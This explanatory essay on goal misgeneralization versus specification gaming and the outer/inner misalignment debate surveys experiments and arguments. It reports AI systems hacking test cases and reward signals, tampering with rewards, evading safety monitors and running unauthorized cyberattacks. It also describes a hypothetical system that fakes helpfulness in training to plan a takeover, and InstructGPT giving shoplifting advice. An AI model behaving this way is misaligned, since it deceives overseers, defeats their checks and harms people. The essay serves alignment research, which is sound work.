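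Shah and colleagues' language model example involved no reinforcement learning on the task. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, with ten worked dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer in the dialogue asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer, although the prompt told it to answer once all values were known. The researchers describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. One could also say that it copied a pattern, and for such a short exchange the two descriptions lead to much the same predictions.

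Their clearest example uses an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and must visit coloured spheres in an order it is not given. In training, an expert bot often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong order, the agent still followed it and did far worse than a random policy. Its observations included its past rewards, so it could in principle have detected the penalties.

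They contrast this with a test in which they flipped the same agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This capability failure did little damage, since an agent that does nothing or acts at random usually scores 0 or 1. Following the anti-expert produced large negative rewards because the agent could still navigate.

### From demonstrations to prediction

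Shah and colleagues point out that most of these cases were deliberately constructed, so they show that goal misgeneralization can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. The anti-expert case was not constructed this way, and neither was their example of InstructGPT, a chatbot that gave advice on shoplifting, though the training feedback may have been at fault in that example. The attributed goals are also not unique. The results of the permeable-wall test fit the goal "move right", but other goals would fit them too, and Shah and colleagues' definition allows a system's behaviour to be consistent with several goals at once.

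In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes, each on a different sequence of tasks. Twelve agents learned to reach a single object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned to reach one object and then a second. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

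The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training required them to be. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of held-out pairs. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour, the reverse of what the yellow gem had suggested. Goals from the first task also persisted after the second. If the two goal objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned to value the new feature less than it otherwise would have.

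To explain these patterns, they proposed a model called latent policy gradients. It summarizes what an agent values in ten numbers, *w*, although the agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. An object with features φ has the value φ · *Sw*, where the matrix *S* sets how fast each feature gains value and how much of that value spills over to other features. Training on a goal object changes *w* until the object's value reaches a fixed level. This explains the effect of shared features. If an agent already values red, a red diamond starts close to that level, so its diamond shape gains little value.

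Brown and Young's model, when fitted only to agents with one task, also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the tasks did almost as well, so the model probably captures only some of the effects of order. Brown and Young used one network design and one random seed per agent. Using a single seed is a real weakness given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found about seeds, although Brown and Young argue that their many similar training sequences partly make up for it.

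### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalized the basic mechanism as a theorem. They call a training environment ambiguous between the training objective *U* and another objective *V* if both have the same optimal policies under all the training conditions. *V* substantially diverges from *U* if, under some other conditions, every policy that is optimal for *V* is very bad for *U*. The theorem applies to any training method that may produce any agent that performs optimally in training. If the environment is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *V*, such a method may produce an agent that pursues *V* in new conditions.

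The result follows almost directly from the definitions and establishes only a possibility. It is useful mainly because it narrows the possible solutions. More reward of the same kind cannot help, so developers must either remove the ambiguity or use a method that favours some optimal agents over others.

Friedl and colleagues apply this to honesty. Suppose a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect without making any mistakes during training. An AI system could learn to report what it believes about the code, or to predict what the engineer would say. These two strategies give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Even perfect feedback in training therefore cannot guarantee an honest system if the training method does not favor either strategy. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, the outcome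 is worse, because every optimal agent then imitates the engineer.

### Training on the situations that matter

If goal misgeneralization arises because training doesn't distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, developers can look for situations that do. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use the term "distinguishing levels" for levels where pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's reward. They ask what happens when such levels are rare in training.

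Ordinary training maximizes average reward, but in practice it stops within some ε of the optimum. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of training. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses no reward on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, this agent is an acceptable result of training.

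Their alternative is to minimize worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent obtains. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on them. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels, however rare they were at first. In the simple case where the agent can see the whole level, an ideal agent has zero regret on every level. Any agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the ideal then has regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including those it meets in deployment.

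Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent. With ordinary training, the mouse went to the wrong place until about 10 percent of levels had the cheese away from the corner. In a version with the cheese on a dish, about 1 percent was enough. All the regret-based methods tested succeeded at 1 percent in the corner maze. The best of them worked in all three environments at every non-zero share tested, but it relied on an algorithm that computed the highest possible reward for each level. Developers of realistic systems would not have such an algorithm.

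Results were less reliable with estimated regret. In a version of Keys and Chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because agents rarely achieved a high reward by chance, so the method underestimated the achievable reward. The approach also requires an adversary that can find or build distinguishing levels, and a reward that is correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that real reward functions may well be wrong in such corner cases.

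## Mapping the categories onto outer and inner alignment

In 2022, Shah and colleagues stated the usual mapping between the newer terms and the outer/inner split, using DeepMind's three specifications. A gap between the ideal and design specifications is specification gaming, or outer misalignment. A gap between the design and revealed specifications is goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment. The boat circling in its lagoon is therefore an outer failure, and the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin is an inner one. This mapping assumes that people can tell which kind of failure has occurred. But if a reward function is wrong only in rare cases, a system that misbehaves in one of them may have learned the wrong goal, or it may be doing exactly what the reward encourages.

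### Where the mapping is inexact

| Failure | Gap between specifications | Usual translation | Where the translation is inexact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Ideal and design | Outer misalignment | The design may be wrong only in situations that training never included |
| Goal misgeneralization | Design and revealed | Inner misalignment | It needs no mesa-optimizer, so some cases are inner misalignment only in the broad sense |
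| Capability misgeneralization | Design and revealed | None | The reward may be correct, and the system pursues no other goal |

The outer/inner split does not cover loss of competence. The agent that got stuck when researchers flipped its view upside down had a correct reward and was not competently pursuing a different goal. Hubinger's definitions therefore treat capability robustness as a separate requirement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, puts most such failures outside misalignment. It reserves "misalignment" for harm that a system causes knowingly, with "knowingly" defined very broadly to include learned biases. Harm that the system did not know about is a "mistake", and a major remedy for mistakes is to make systems more capable.

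The place of mesa-optimizers is less settled. Shah and colleagues call mesa-optimization a type of goal misgeneralization, in which the model searches for actions that serve an explicitly represented objective. Langosco and colleagues call the two distinct, because an agent can misgeneralize its goal without any internal search, and a mesa-optimizer can have the right objective. Such a mesa-optimizer may still cause trouble by its choice of means, for example if a system built to predict events makes self-fulfilling prophecies. A mesa-optimizer might also deceive people in situations it trained on, whereas Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in new situations.

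Their account seems more accurate, since a mesa-optimizer with the right objective has not misgeneralized anything. But the disagreement is partly about words. They concede in a footnote that if "mesa-optimization" is defined broadly enough, its misaligned form may be the same as goal misgeneralization.

### A test based on reward

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two main categories by whether a misbehaving system scores high or low on the reward as written. Richard Ngo extended this into a fuller classification in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022). Suppose developers train a policy until it earns high reward, then put it in a new environment without further training. If it behaves incompetently, that is a capability failure. If it behaves competently and as people wish, it is aligned. If it competently does something undesirable, the failure is outer when the policy earns high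 reward and inner when it earns low reward. Ngo includes "undesirable" because a policy could earn little reward while doing something people welcome, and it would be odd to call that misaligned.

The test requires someone to work out the reward in the new environment. This is easy for a coin worth 10 points, and fairly easy for a program that learned Go against other programs and now plays a person. But if a policy moves from a simulation to the real world, or from one task to another, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward function, even if that function consists of human judgements. Ngo expects the most worrying failures to come from policies that stay competent across such large changes, where the test is least reliable.

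### The pull-request quiz

Rohin Shah posed this difficulty as a quiz in 2023. In it, an AI system writes pull requests, which are proposed code changes. Human programmers review each one and merge it if it is useful, and the system earns reward for every merge. The reviewers make no mistakes during training. After deployment, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging useless changes.

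Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers whether this was outer or inner misalignment, and a majority said outer. He also gave them a longer version, in which the system had noticed that it was in training and wrote useful code only to win the reviewers' trust, while already planning to take over the world. Almost everyone called this inner misalignment. But the longer version only adds information to the same story. If that information makes the failure inner, the researchers should have called the short version ambiguous at most, rather than outer.

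The group was small, and people changed their minds quickly once they discussed the question, so the quiz is evidence about first intuitions rather than considered views. Shah suggested that people may say "outer" when a story focuses on the training process and "inner" when it focuses on the system's thinking. He also suspected that some reserve "inner" for deliberate deception. Neither habit classifies failures well, because most serious failures involve both a training process and a system whose reasoning leads to a harmful act, usually with some deception.

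The reward test does not settle which kind of failure this is, because the answer depends on the design specification. If the specification is the probability that a programmer clicks "merge", the farms score very high and the failure is specification gaming. If it is how well the code does its job, as a programmer would judge it, the farms score badly and the failure is goal misgeneralization. The training records fit both specifications, because the reviewers merged exactly the useful changes during training. Choosing between them means deciding what reward the developers "would have" given in a situation that never arose. A reader of the quiz replied that developers can often find this out by running the reward function or asking the reviewers. The reader's own objection, shared by advocates of the generalization-focused approach, was that a reward nobody gave cannot have influenced the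 system, and Shah agreed.

### Sorting by objective, by feedback or by cause

Shah compared several ways of making the outer/inner split precise. They lead to different verdicts on his quiz:

| Way of sorting | What it asks | Verdict on the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Objective-based | Does the gap lie between the ideal and design objectives, or between the design and revealed ones? | Depends on how one describes the design objective |
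| Generalization-based, judging outputs only | Did the developers reward any bad outputs in training? | Both versions are inner |
| Generalization-based, judging outputs and reasons | Did the developers reward any bad outputs, or good outputs produced for bad reasons? | The short version is ambiguous and the longer one is outer |
| Root-cause | Did wrong rewards or the model's inductive bias mainly cause the failure? | Open to dispute |

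The generalization-based approach considers only the feedback that developers actually gave, so it doesn't require imagining hypothetical rewards, such as those for farms. Its categories also match the available fixes, which are better feedback for outer failures and more varied training situations or a different inductive bias for inner ones. However, someone still has to define "good feedback", and the table shows that the definition can change whether a failure counts as outer or inner. It is also unclear how much bad feedback makes a failure outer rather than inner.

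A commenter found that the categories also miss the case where a system causes a catastrophe during training, despite good feedback and no distribution shift. Shah answered that one can count everything before the system begins to carry out its plan as training and everything after as the test. He admitted that "generalization" would be a misleading name if every later situation exactly matched an earlier one, but did not expect that to happen.

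The root-cause approach comes from Ngo, who wanted to avoid asking what reward a policy would get in a new environment. The policy isn't trained there, so any misbehaviour must come from the rewards it received earlier and from how it generalizes. Ngo suggests measuring how much developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the failure. The failure is clearly outer if a few easily corrected examples had a large effect, and clearly inner if a strong inductive bias would have caused it despite almost any change to the rewards. Rewards and generalization both contribute to everything a policy does, so many cases will fall in between. Shah objects that there is often no single root cause.

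Ngo's answer also depends on the available technology. If researchers learn to base rewards on a network's internal activity, they could penalize faults that rewards can't penalize today, and more failures would count as outer. He welcomes this because outer failures are easier to understand and fix.

He applies the same idea to a policy's goals, which he defines as internal representations of features of outcomes that correlate strongly with how highly the policy values those outcomes. Misaligned goals are an outer failure to the extent that different training rewards would have prevented them. A policy with no such representations is neither aligned nor misaligned, so this version excludes some simpler agents that researchers have described as misgeneralizing.

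Finally, Ngo considers systems that keep learning after deployment. If their goals change readily in response to new feedback, a catastrophe would mainly be the result of developers choosing bad rewards. If their goals resist change, the cause predates that feedback. For example, a penalty might teach a system only that people catch a certain kind of misbehaviour, leaving it motivated to misbehave when unobserved. Ngo accepts that there is no natural cutoff, in training steps, for what counts as "readily". One possible boundary is whether feedback can change the system's goals before the system does irreversible damage.

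Shah concluded that people should stop trying to sort arbitrary failures into outer and inner ones, though he still considered CoastRunners and CoinRun clear cases. He recommended using the ideas to plan instead, by deciding what counts as good feedback, building a process that provides it, then searching for new situations in which the system would act badly and correcting that behavior. He preferred to talk directly about the quality of feedback, the range of training data, and what a system knows that its overseers do not.

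### A defence of the split

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes defends the outer/inner split for one kind of system, a reinforcement learning agent whose reward depends only on its outward behaviour. An outer failure is when such an agent earns reward for doing the wrong thing, and an inner failure is when it earns reward for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. Byrnes counts both versions of the quiz as inner, because the system never earned reward during training for behaviour its programmers did not want.

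This is the generalization-based approach with "good feedback" defined by outputs alone, as Shah pointed out. Developers can use it to decide when to leave the reward alone. If the reward already matches the behaviour they want, replacing it with another reward based on behaviour can only make things worse, though a different training environment may still help.

Byrnes limits the defence to systems trained on their outward behaviour alone. He thinks training a powerful system this way is almost certainly a terrible plan, and that the two terms lose their meaning once the reward also depends on the system's thoughts. Shah thought the terms could be extended to that case by asking whether the feedback encourages the system to do the right thing for the right reasons. Another critic objected that "inner" suggests there is a correct reward that the system only has to absorb. Many goals that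 differ outside the training situations fit the rewards given in training, so the hard part is getting the system to generalize to the intended goal.

### An undecided case

Even Byrnes's version can be applied only if we know what feedback the developers gave, and this is uncertain for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, the model suggested targeting a less busy or less closely monitored part of the store and switching bar codes. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training included few harmful requests. If so, informative answers would have earned good ratings almost everywhere in training, and the model carried the goal of giving them over to a question it should have refused.

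But OpenAI had told the people rating answers during training to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. The raters might therefore have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the feedback was wrong and the model learned what the feedback rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were noisy, with only some raters preferring the harmful answer. Shah and colleagues did not decide between these explanations. If the developer's guess is right, more records might not settle the question, because the raters disagreed.

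### How recent texts use the terms

Recent overviews keep two categories but divide them differently. Shah, Irpan and colleagues say specification gaming occurs when a specification is flawed, and connect goal misgeneralization with underspecification, where several goals fit the training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* instead treats underspecification as a common cause of goal misspecification and attributes goal misgeneralization to limited training data.

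The two papers partly describe different things. In *Superintelligent Agents*, the request is underspecified, as when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and did not think to exclude his food and his daughter. For the DeepMind researchers, the training data do not determine the goal. "Underspecified" can have either meaning in this literature, so readers should check which one a writer intends.

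The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses the simplest version of the distinction. In goal misspecification, developers or users give a system an imperfect proxy for what they want. Its example is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at answering correctly. In goal misgeneralization, a system draws the wrong general lessons from its training data, as with the agent that ignored the coin. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found little evidence that goal misgeneralization was then a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose systems.

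Writers disagree more openly about reward tampering, in which a system takes control of the mechanism that delivers its reward, for instance by overwriting the reward value in the computer's memory. The reward test is ambiguous here because the tampered record shows a high score, while the original function might give a very low one. Ngo therefore puts tampering in a category of its own. *Superintelligent Agents* calls it a kind of goal misgeneralization, because developers want the system to learn their goals and it learns to value the reward signal instead. But the paper also argues that tampering is the correct conclusion for a capable system that takes maximizing reward seriously, which makes it sound more like a fault in the objective.

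### Experiments in which the causes meet

Shah, Irpan and colleagues give reward tampering as an example of misalignment with both causes. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained language models in environments that rewarded minor specification gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to alter their own code to change their reward. They had learned to exploit small loopholes because the rewards were flawed, and they generalized from these to a more serious one.

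*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) removed the flawed rewards and still produced misbehaviour. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing code that treated the faulty case as an exception, which they counted as a hack. When they also instructed the model to pass the tests even if that required such special handling, it hacked 28 percent of the time.

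They then built a training set of 146 honest solutions by sampling ten answers to each problem, screening out hacks with another language model, and checking the rest by hand, which caught two or three more. When they trained a copy of the model on these solutions with the instruction that encouraged hacking still in place, it hacked less often. They trained another copy on the same solutions with the instruction deleted, and it hacked significantly more than the original model on new problems of the same type. It hacked nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks with the instruction in place.

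The likely explanation is in the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned test cases, 32 percent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 percent noted that one test was wrong. Without the instruction, nothing obvious prompted these thoughts, so training taught the model to think about passing tests unasked. The researchers did not check this directly by training a model on the answers alone. The effect also depended on how often the model hacked before training. The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. Deleting the instruction still always led to more hacking than keeping it.

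This result fits neither category well. Every final answer in the training set was honest, so there was no misspecification in the usual sense. The test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems, and the researchers note that their training data were not underspecified as they are in goal misgeneralization. The failure is inner if good feedback only has to reward good outputs, but outer if it must also reward good reasons. The researchers do not think this mechanism explains why leading models hack today, and they tested it only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

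Studies of larger-scale training start from faulty rewards. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking in its production training can lead to broader misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute, found some of the effect outside production training, as its title indicates.

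For *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of its large Opus models on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated evaluations, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. It remained aligned where there was no clear grader. Under the reward test, much of this misbehavior would count as specification gaming, since the model misbehaved in order to score well. But it had also learned to pursue high scores in training and kept doing so in new environments, so how it generalized mattered too. On Ngo's account, the problem is mainly an outer failure, because better rewards in the 80 environments might have prevented it.

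Developers face the same uncertainty when they investigate real failures. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It found that what it calls biased reasoning had become less common in its production models over time, and it suspects that updated training environments are responsible. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added tests that directly target these behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted bounds.
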